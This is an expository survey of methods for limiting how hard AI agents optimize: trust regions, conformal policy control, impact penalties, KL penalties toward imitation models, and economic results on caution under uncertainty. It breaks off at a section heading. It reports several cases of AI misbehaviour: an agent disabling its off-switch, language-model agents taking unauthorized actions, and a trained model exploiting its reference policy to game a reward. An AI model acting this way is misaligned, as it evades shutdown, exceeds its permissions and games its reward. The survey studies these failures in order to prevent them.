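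*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simpler method, PPO, which became a common way to train language models. PPO stops rewarding changes that move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a good action had a probability of 10%, the learner gains nothing by raising it above 12% in one update. The policy may still overshoot, because this only removes the incentive to go further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ε as a hyperparameter, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from TRPO's bound and a limit δ.

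Neither method, as usually implemented, checks whether the last update produced the gain the learner predicted. If the learner predicts a gain of 10 and its return falls by 3, a classical trust-region optimizer would undo the update and shrink the region. TRPO would keep the new policy and allow an equally large change next time, although the fresh experience it gathers does improve its next prediction.

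These limits also apply to each update separately, so they restrict the speed of optimization more than its strength. An action probability that starts at 0.1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 at each update reaches 49% after 34 updates.

Some researchers have restored the test. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) adjusts the radius by the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, and *Reinforced Model Predictive Control via Trust-Region Quasi-Newton Policy Optimization* (2024) does the same for a controller, using the cost measured in each episode. But *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) warns that noisy measurements can shrink the radius towards zero even when the model is good. Suppose an update delivers its predicted gain of 1 point, but the scores of single episodes have a standard deviation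 of 10. If the learner averages 100 episodes before the update and 100 after it, the measured ratio will fall below 1/4 about 30% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take almost 1,000 episodes on each side. The 2025 paper instead bases the radius on the length of the step that a standard training algorithm would take, which again leaves the model's predictions untested.

The result also has to measure what the designers want. When a reward model scores a language model's answers, a ratio test would compare the learner's prediction with the reward model's score. The ratio could stay close to 1 at every update while the answers got worse.

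### Setting a threshold from records

Conformal methods set a limit from existing records, so the agent doesn't have to try a step first. Upadhyay's UNIQ used conformal calibration only to rescale its ensemble's disagreement, but the method can also control how often things go wrong. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a system with an adjustable threshold, where a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any example. The designer has n calibration examples, a tolerated average loss α, and a number B that no loss can exceed. The procedure picks the least strict threshold for which

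(total loss on the n examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added B stands for the loss on the next example, which the formula assumes will be as large as possible. With B = 1 and α = 5%, the calibration losses can total at most 4 if there are 99 examples and must total zero if there are 19. With fewer than 19, no threshold can pass.

The proof requires the next example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The expected loss on the next example is then at most α, however bad the system's model is. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation averages over both the calibration data and the next example, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too lax.

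### Conformal policy control

An agent that changes its policy also changes which actions occur, so the next example no longer resembles the old records. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using how much likelier the new policy makes an action, which the agent can calculate even though it can't be sure how the world will respond.

The method starts with a safe policy whose average loss is already within the user's tolerance α. The safe policy acts for a while, and someone records which of its actions violated a constraint. Designers may then train an optimized policy in any way they like. The method combines the two policies by capping how far the optimized one can exceed the safe one:

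capped policy ∝ min(optimized probability, β × safe probability)

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy. In an example with three actions, only C violates the constraint, and it always does.

| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Capped at β = 5, before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| B | 19% | 40% | 40% | 73% |
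| C | 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |

To choose β, the method estimates the risk of each capped policy from the safe policy's records. It gives each record a weight w, which is the number of times likelier the capped policy is to take that action than the safe policy was. At β = 5 each recorded C counts about nine times. The estimate again includes an imaginary next action with the worst possible loss, and gives it the largest weight, w_max:

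estimated risk = (weighted losses + w_max × B) / (total weight + w_max)

The method raises β until this estimate would exceed α. If the tolerance is 10% and the records contain the three actions in exactly the expected shares, the limit depends on the number of records as follows.

| Records | Violations among them | Largest β | How often the capped policy takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.78 | 5.3% |
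| 1,000 | 10 | 5.05 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.50 | 9.9% |

On this view, optimization strength scales with the records of tested results instead of the agent's confidence. A quantilizer also caps how much likelier any action can become, at a factor of 1/q, but its designer has to find q some other way.

The agent chooses actions by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the optimized policy and keeps it with probability β × safe probability / optimized probability, capped at 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 5 it always keeps A and B but keeps C only a tenth of the time. It rejects about 45% of draws, but neither policy needs retraining, and users with different tolerances can share them.

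### Why the search starts at the safe end

Ordinary conformal risk control can start with the most aggressive threshold and stop at the first one that passes, because every stricter threshold would pass too. But the estimated risk of a capped policy may rise and fall as β increases. If the estimates at β = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 are 3%, 6%, 12%, 15% and 9%, a search from the aggressive end with a tolerance of 10% would choose β = 20. The 9% estimate may be low only by luck, which is the optimizer's curse applied to risk. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without the assumption about stricter thresholds, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is.

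Prinster and colleagues therefore start at the safe end and stop before the first failure, which gives β = 2 in this example. This isn't quite enough for a guarantee at α. They construct a counterexample for the version with adjustable losses, in which the search runs in the safe direction and the expected loss is still 1.5 times α. Their guarantee for policies has an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

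Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one record replaces another. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem also requires the capped policy to change smoothly with β. The cap ensures this, because doubling β at most doubles or halves an action's probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), by Angelopoulos, independently bases a guarantee on this kind of stability, but for settings that change the loss rather than the policy.

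The theorem assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of improvement. The working algorithm treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates w_max from a sample, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

### The experiments

The first experiment tests only the safe-to-aggressive search, on a language model's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. Another model splits each answer into claims, and the system deletes those below a confidence threshold. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. A stricter threshold can increase this share, because deleting one true claim from an answer with two true claims and one false claim raises it from 33% to 50%. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average false share stayed at or below the tolerance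 in all 20 cases, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, often many more.

In the second experiment, a learner with 48 initial records chooses ten more to learn from, one at a time, and prefers those it is most uncertain about. The experiment used three datasets, on a robot arm, the noise of aircraft wings and the use of health care. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial constraint that unusual records were more likely to violate, and set the tolerance for violations at 20%. The capped learner kept to the tolerance while its prediction error fell, and in some cases it ended with a lower error than the uncapped learner. Prinster and colleagues call the lower error surprising, but they had also given the records that violated the constraint much noisier labels, so a learner that avoided them got better data.

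The third experiment imitates protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols, some of which are infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce. Over 20 rounds, the model trains on pairs of better and worse sequences. Without a cap, the infeasible share of its proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap limited that share, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without it, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Prinster and colleagues describe this as moderate risk control. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable when each failure wastes one laboratory test, but the result gives no reason to expect that a cap strict enough to prevent serious harm would also improve performance.

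Another comparison used a standard method for optimizing under unknown constraints, with a tolerance of 40%. On its own, the method exceeded the tolerance at all three randomness settings. Adding the cap kept it well below 40%, and it earned about as much reward or slightly more.

### What the records have to contain

The guarantee depends on having a safe policy to start from. Prinster and colleagues answer that any baseline with an acceptable risk will do, and that a user who knows little can choose a loose tolerance. That works for protein design, but in a field where no existing practice is safe enough, the method has no baseline to start from. Like a KL penalty towards a learned imitator, the cap can only be as good as the policy it refers to.

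Someone must also observe the violations. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, every patient's recorded loss this year will be zero. The situations the agent meets must also keep coming from the same source. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for changes and recalibrating, but an agent that acts over many steps changes its own later situations. As with a quantilizer, designers can treat a whole plan as a single action, but then the probability ratios of the steps multiply. If each word of a 500-word text is 5% likelier under the optimized policy, the whole text is about 39 billion times likelier, so rejection sampling with a modest cap would discard nearly every such text.

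The guarantee also covers only average risk. A medical assistant with a 5% tolerance for harm could meet it while harming half the patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and nobody else. Prinster and colleagues contrast their method with Seldonian algorithms, which return a policy only if it meets the constraint with high probability. These algorithms are more cautious, but they can't make an unsafe policy safe by capping it.

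Bayesians will object that building trust from records is slow. An engineer can know from physics that a new bridge will hold before anyone drives over it. But the cap restricts a well-understood action as much as a reckless one if the safe policy rarely took either.

### Harms that have never occurred

The method allows for harms that aren't in its records by adding an imaginary next action, which always gets the worst possible loss. If none of n records contains a violation and B = 1, the estimated risk is roughly w_max / (n + w_max), so w_max can be at most about nα/(1 − α). With 10,000 clean records and a tolerance of 1%, no action can become more than about 101 times as likely as it was under the safe policy. That is 6.7 bits of optimization, and each further bit requires doubling the number of clean records.

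If the safe policy would cause a harm one time in a million, the records almost certainly contain no example of it, but the capped policy causes it at most about once in 9,900 actions, well within the tolerance. If the safe policy would cause the harm one time in a thousand, the capped policy might cause it 10% of the time, but the chance that 10,000 records would contain no example is about one in 22,000. Whatever the cap, the capped policy never takes an action that the safe policy never takes. The method therefore offers some protection against harms that nobody has seen, without anyone having to predict them.

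This protection requires a very large number of clean records if it has to cover catastrophes. If one possible harm is a million times worse than an ordinary violation, B must be a million. With a tolerance equal to one ordinary violation per hundred actions, the agent would then need about 100 million clean records before it could depart from the safe policy at all. Setting B lower would let the agent start sooner, but the guarantee would no longer cover that harm. Even with the right B, the reply depends on familiar actions keeping their familiar consequences. If a routine action becomes dangerous because something else in the world has changed, neither the old records nor the cap protects against it.

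## The view that limits should hold however confident the agent is

An agent that knows its model is poor will hold back under most of the rules described so far. The dangerous agent is one that is confident in a wrong model. A limit that loosens with confidence gives this agent the most freedom, and so does a limit based on test results if the tests missed the error. Some researchers therefore want limits that don't depend on what the agent believes.

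Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, with 99% confidence in its world model for 900 of them and 60% for the other 100. It is perfectly calibrated, so the model is wrong in 9 of the first group and 40 of the second. If its optimization strength scales with its confidence, it searches hard in the first group and gently in the second. If a hard search of a wrong model does 100 units of harm and a gentle search does 1, the total harm is 940 units, 900 of them from the 9 confident errors. An agent that always searched gently would do 49 units of harm.

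An agent that always searches gently gives up the benefits of hard search in the 891 cases where its confidence was justified. With these numbers, the coupling is better if each of those searches gains more than 1 extra unit. If a confident error did a million units of harm, each search would have to gain about 10,000 extra units. The argument for fixed limits is therefore stronger the more harm a single mistake could do.

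### Penalizing impact

One way to limit an agent is to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of such penalties:

reward = specified reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is the state that would have resulted from a safe default, usually doing nothing. The designer fixes λ in advance. This makes the agent's actions milder without weakening its search.

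Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by the options that the agent destroys:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

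*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which a box that the agent can push but not pull blocks its way to a goal. A score hidden from the agent deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. We can see how relative reachability handles this in an empty room four cells wide and three cells high, with the box starting in one of the two middle cells. The box can be in any of the 12 cells and the agent in any of the other 11, so there are 132 states, and the agent can initially reach them all.

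| Where the box ends up | States the agent can still reach | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The other middle cell | 132 | 0 |
| Against a long wall, outside the corners | 44 | 0.67 |
| In a corner | 11 | 0.92 |

Suppose the route that puts the box in a corner is two steps shorter than one that leaves it in the middle, and the agent loses 1 point per step. The agent then takes the longer route if λ is above about 2.2. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would give the wall and the corner the same penalty.

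Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could still earn under the i-th function after taking action a in state s. The formulas are:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale = Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

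AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

If the agent could earn 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary functions by doing nothing, and 4, 8 and 4 after pushing a box, the penalty is 8 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the push lowers the agent's reward by 0.27. The increase from 2 to 4 adds to the penalty because gaining abilities can be dangerous too. For example, if people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would let it earn more under almost every auxiliary function.

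Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the specified reward might be wrong. Confidence still affects the limit, but it is the designer's confidence, which the agent can't revise.

### From gridworlds to language-model agents

The early experiments showed that the choice of baseline, the state a penalty compares the world with, matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish off the belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, several versions of the penalty made it rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward and put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

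Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds. An AUP agent that looked nine steps ahead got the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability with the older baseline failed in two. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random function was enough to avoid many side effects.

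Side effects remain common in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized action such as changing the wrong record. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that ask each other for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, an explicit penalty for this harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. But this penalty requires specifying the harm to avoid, which AUP was supposed to make unnecessary.

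Other current limits work from outside the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls that are hard to reverse. An agent can't loosen these limits by being confident, but someone has to know which permissions are safe and which actions are hard to reverse.

### Model error in the penalty

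An impact penalty is also vulnerable to confident error, because the agent calculates it using its own world model. Suppose the agent in the room with the box wrongly believes that it can pull boxes. It then calculates that it could still reach all 132 states after pushing the box into a corner, so the deviation is zero, and the penalty stays at zero even if λ is a thousand times larger.

The gridworld experiments mostly avoided this problem. Krakovna and colleagues had their agent learn reachability from the moves it had seen, but used a perfect simulator to determine what would happen if it did nothing. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models, although the auxiliary Q-values were learned. In the reachability experiments, the agent also began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. If it never discovers an option, it counts that option as unreachable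 both before and after its action, so it receives no penalty for destroying it.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) trace side effects to models that leave out parts of the world, and consider such gaps inevitable in complex settings. Lindner and colleagues limit their study to the side effects that would remain even if the agent found the best policy for its specified reward.

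A very accurate model can also cause problems. Many environments are chaotic, so ordinary movements may eventually change something as large as the weather. An agent that predicts this in detail gives almost every action a large penalty and does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues reject limiting the agent's predictions, because the agent needs them to avoid side effects. They also point out that doing nothing is a bad baseline for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

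Several proposals make limits of this kind depend on uncertainty. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests forbidding actions that have high impact and low or very uncertain value, such as restraining someone the model predicts will commit a crime. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain which of several rewards is right and should stay able to pursue any of them. Both deal with uncertainty about what is valuable. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an ensemble's uncertainty about what actions will do, but its penalty doesn't measure impact.

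Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to combining the two. Several overseers, which may include uncertainty estimates, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far these scores differ from the scores of a cautious default action. After each step, the weight of the penalty changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (observed loss − tolerated loss)

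They tested this on text-adventure games with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as overseers. In one game, the player committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% without oversight and 10.9% with oversight and a target of 10%. Its average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference well within the variation between runs.

This brings back the weakness that fixed limits are meant to avoid. With η = 0.1 and a tolerated loss of 5%, each safe step lowers λ by 0.005, so a λ of 0.5 falls to zero after 100 safe steps. The penalty then no longer discourages the agent from taking a disastrous next step. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

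### A fixed distance from a trusted policy

The KL penalty from RLHF is the usual restraint in language model training. It depends on the model's total divergence from a reference model, whereas PPO's clipping depends on the size of each update. Developers don't have to list the harmful outputs, and any output to which the reference model assigns zero probability stays impossible as long as the divergence is finite.

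Rare behaviour gets much less protection, as in offline reinforcement learning. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain, or raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 76%.

A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee a fixed budget either. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to train a language model with a constant penalty per token, the unit of text it writes. Once the model found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning anything useful, so they switched to a design that can't exceed a chosen total divergence.

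### Searching a smaller region for the wrong thing

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that keeping a model near its starting point limits how far it optimizes a faulty proxy without fixing the proxy, and may also block useful improvements. They prefer to change the objective.

The method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across every set of rewards whose total distance from the reward model's scores is at most δ. Regret is measured against the best policy for the same set of rewards. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 0. This table shows how often each rule would give each answer.

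| Distrust of the scores (δ) | Best worst-case reward | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 20 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 40%, 35%, 25% |

Both rules hedge more as distrust grows, but the regret rule makes more use of the reward model's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the ranking is correct, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the other rule, even if the scores are wrong.

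In the working version, δ grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, on the reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable as answers become less familiar. KL divergence then measures how much to distrust the reward model and does not itself limit optimization. This version also ties optimization strength to confidence, using distance from the starting model as a proxy for uncertainty.

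Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and judged it with a separate reward model. The table shows each method's largest improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs, and how far the model had moved from it by that point.

| Method | Highest improvement | KL divergence at that point, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rule with growing δ | 1.43 | 32.5 |
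| GRPO, a common training method | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

These results support using regret rather than worst-case reward, but they provide little evidence about fixed KL limits because none of the methods compared had an explicit KL penalty. All the methods could also perform worse after moving too far from the starting model. Choosing the best point required the separate reward model, which developers may not have when they need it most.

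As the objection says, a limit doesn't repair the proxy, but it can restrict the damage from a proxy that is wrong in ways nobody anticipated, including errors larger than δ allows. How well it does this depends mainly on how trustworthy the reference policy is.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

Developers usually can't measure how far an agent's policy is from a trusted person's, so they train a model to imitate people and measure the distance from that model instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows why this may provide little safety.

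Suppose a person never deletes backups, and an imitator gives deletion a 1% probability because it hasn't seen enough to rule it out. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person. Optimization makes this worse, because an agent that gains from deleting backups can raise the probability of deletion far above 1% while adding little to its divergence from the imitator.

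The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. The proof resembles Cohen and Hutter's argument about twin world models, but here the twin causes the danger:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first time the agent sees some new kind of message.
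2. For every hypothesis about the person, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts that the person will pursue nearly maximal reward.
3. Each twin needs only a little extra code, to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. If this takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the original.
4. The data can't separate the twins from the originals, because their predictions have been identical so far.

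After the event, the imitator therefore assigns at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability to the reward-seeking policy, even though the person would never have behaved this way. An agent can adopt that policy with a total KL divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the total is about 21 nats, whether the agent goes on acting for an hour or a century.

More training data helps, but extremely slowly. As more simple events appear in the data, the simplest event that is still unprecedented takes more code to describe, but the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation, another measure of distance, works even worse. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the person.

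Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student, in conversations of 256 tokens. The teacher earned a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

With a total budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. The teacher's first few silences used much of the budget. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained teacher's conversations better than the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time.

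Ten nats over 256 tokens is probably a looser limit than the average of 0.04 nats per token makes it seem. According to the paper, it is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the model that imitated them. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was lower.

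The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, with little penalty, turn an imitator towards a simple behaviour that is rare in people, but not that reward-seeking strategies are generally simple enough for this. The behaviour in the experiment, a teacher staying silent, is also not catastrophic. The theorem relies on an ideal imitator that is impossible to build.

### An anchor that can recognize its own ignorance

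As a remedy, the paper proposes an imitator that is pessimistic about what the person might do. It keeps the most probable hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It assigns the leftover probability to asking the person for help.

| Hypothesis | Repair the file | Restore a backup | Delete the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
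| C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

Here the imitator asks for help 20% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person, and an action that the person would never take is impossible. Keeping enough hypotheses makes it very likely that the true one stays among them. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero over time.

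Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible hypothesis.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, give a reason for that reluctance. They trained neural networks to copy experts and used the copies as reference policies for robots. Away from the demonstrations, the networks became almost certain about actions they had no good reason to recommend. When both policies are normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term

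(difference between their average actions)² / (2 × variance of the reference policy)

If the reference policy's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its former value, this term becomes a hundred times as large. The penalty then forces the robot to copy bad actions in situations the expert never demonstrated.

In one task, a simulated hand had to open a door. Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same average actions and changed only their uncertainty. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data, the hand eventually succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With neural-network estimates of uncertainty, including ensembles, it succeeded at most 20% of the time. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem.

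The two remedies have opposite effects under uncertainty. Where the Gaussian process is uncertain, its large variance weakens the KL penalty, so the robot is free to explore. Where the pessimistic imitator's hypotheses disagree, it assigns less probability to actions, so the agent must ask for help. Exploration makes sense for a simulated hand that can try the door again, but not for an agent that might delete the only backups, which is better off asking.

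Both remedies depend on a reference policy that represents its own uncertainty about what the expert would do, so the limit still depends on confidence even when the KL budget is fixed. As the pessimistic imitator's hypotheses come to agree, it withholds less probability, and the same budget lets the agent do more. The agent's confidence in its own plans no longer matters, but the limit can still fail if the imitator is wrongly confident about the expert.

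## Does more uncertainty call for weaker action?

Many of these proposals rest on an intuition that an agent should do less when it understands less. Economists have studied this intuition since the 1950s, using problems simple enough to solve exactly. In the usual example, a central bank wants to keep inflation at a target and can lower inflation by raising interest rates. Let x be how far inflation will be above the target if the bank does nothing, r the size of the rate rise, and k how far inflation falls for each unit of r. Inflation then misses the target by

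y = x − kr

If the bank knows x and k, it sets r = x/k and hits the target exactly.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

Now suppose that other events, such as a change in the oil price, add a random amount u to inflation, with an average of zero. The bank wants the average of y² to be as small as possible:

average loss = (x − kr)² + variance of u

The bank can't affect the second term, so r = x/k is still the best choice, however large the variance.

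Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved in the 1950s that if losses are quadratic and actions have linear effects, an agent can act optimally by making its best forecast and treating it as certain. This result, called certainty equivalence, also holds for problems with many periods. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* includes a numerical example in which the best response is about 0.52 times the current deviation, whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0 or 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 adds about 250 to the expected loss.

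It makes no difference whether u comes from chance or from the bank's ignorance of the current state of the economy. An agent can know very little about its surroundings and still have no reason to act more mildly, provided its own actions don't make the outcome less predictable.

### Brainard's smaller dose

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the policy works. Suppose the effect of each unit of r has an average of k and a standard deviation of σ, and is independent of u. The average loss becomes:

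average loss = (x − kr)² + σ²r² + variance of u

The new term grows with r, because a larger action multiplies the uncertainty about its effect. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives −2k(x − kr) + 2σ²r = 0, and therefore

r = x / (k + σ²/k)

The table shows the result for x = k = 1, leaving out the variance of u.

| Uncertainty about the effect (σ) | Best response (r) | Loss with the best response | Loss with the full response, r = 1 |
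|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

With σ = 0.5, the bank leaves a fifth of the deviation in place, on average, to make the outcome less variable. Central bankers often cite this result in defence of caution. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) quotes Mario Draghi, who said as president of the European Central Bank that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

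Brainard's formula often allows more than tiny steps. In *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, Martin (1999) writes the best response as a fraction, 1/(1 + v²), of the response that would be best under certainty. Here v is σ/k, the standard deviation of the policy's effect divided by its mean. If σ is 10% of k, the bank should reduce its response by only about 1%. The fraction never reaches zero, so Brainard's policymaker always responds at least partly.

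The formula favours small values of r because the bank knows most about what happens when it leaves rates at their usual level. Dupraz and colleagues describe the policy as biased towards that level for this reason. But doing nothing isn't always the action an agent understands best, as the example of the car on the motorway shows. Brainard's argument therefore gives some support to measuring an agent's restraint against a reference policy instead of against inaction.

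### When uncertainty favours a stronger response

Brainard noted that his result can reverse if two uncertainties are correlated. Suppose inflation of 1 point carries over into the next period with an average strength of 1, and each unit of r removes an average of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two strengths are independent, the best response is 0.8. If they have a covariance of 0.4, Martin's formula gives (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, which is more than the bank would do under certainty. The policy then tends to work best when inflation is most persistent, so a strong response partly insures the bank against the worst cases. Martin reports that studies of the American and British economies found little sign that this effect is large enough to matter, but an Australian study favoured a stronger response.

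Uncertainty about how long a disturbance will last can have the same result without any correlation. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, gives a model in which the bank must act before it sees today's disturbance. It knows that a fraction ρ of yesterday's will carry over, and it chooses a fixed fraction a of yesterday's disturbance to offset. Apart from a constant, the average loss is proportional to

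(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²)

A bank that knows ρ sets a = ρ. Suppose the bank knows only that ρ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. If it sets a = 0.5, it is wrong by 0.3 in either case, but the error adds 2.7 times as much loss when ρ is 0.8 because persistent disturbances build up. Average loss is lowest at a = 0.64, so the bank should respond more strongly than if it knew that ρ was 0.5.

*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains the asymmetry by how quickly mistakes fade. A central bank that overreacts has overestimated how long a disturbance will persist, so the overshoot soon disappears, whereas one that underreacts has underestimated it, so the remaining deviation lasts longer. When a bank is unsure about both persistence and the effect of its policy, theory alone doesn't determine whether it should respond more or less strongly.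 *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandão-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the years after the pandemic and concludes that uncertainty justified concentrating interest rate rises early.

Some of the strongest responses come from robust control, a branch of engineering in which the designer chooses the rule with the least bad worst case, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) applies this method to a small model of the US economy. The central bank in the model sets the interest rate as a weighted sum of inflation and the output gap, which is how far output exceeds its sustainable level.

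| What the rule guards against | Multiplier for inflation | Multiplier for the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| No model error | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| The worst mix of shocks and model errors | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The largest time-varying model errors that any such rule can withstand | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Onatski and Stock explain that a particularly bad case for the bank is an economy that is unstable if left alone and hardly responds to interest rates. A mild policy would then let inflation run out of control. The strong rule makes the economy more volatile if the original model is about right, but it limits the damage in the worst case.

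Onatski and Stock prefer to guard against time-varying errors in the model alone, which raises the multipliers much less than the rule with a multiplier of 6.42 does. When they assumed that the errors stay constant over time, the multiplier for inflation fell towards 1 as the errors grew. So even within robust control, whether more uncertainty calls for weaker action depends on which errors the designer considers possible.

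### Barlevy's explanation

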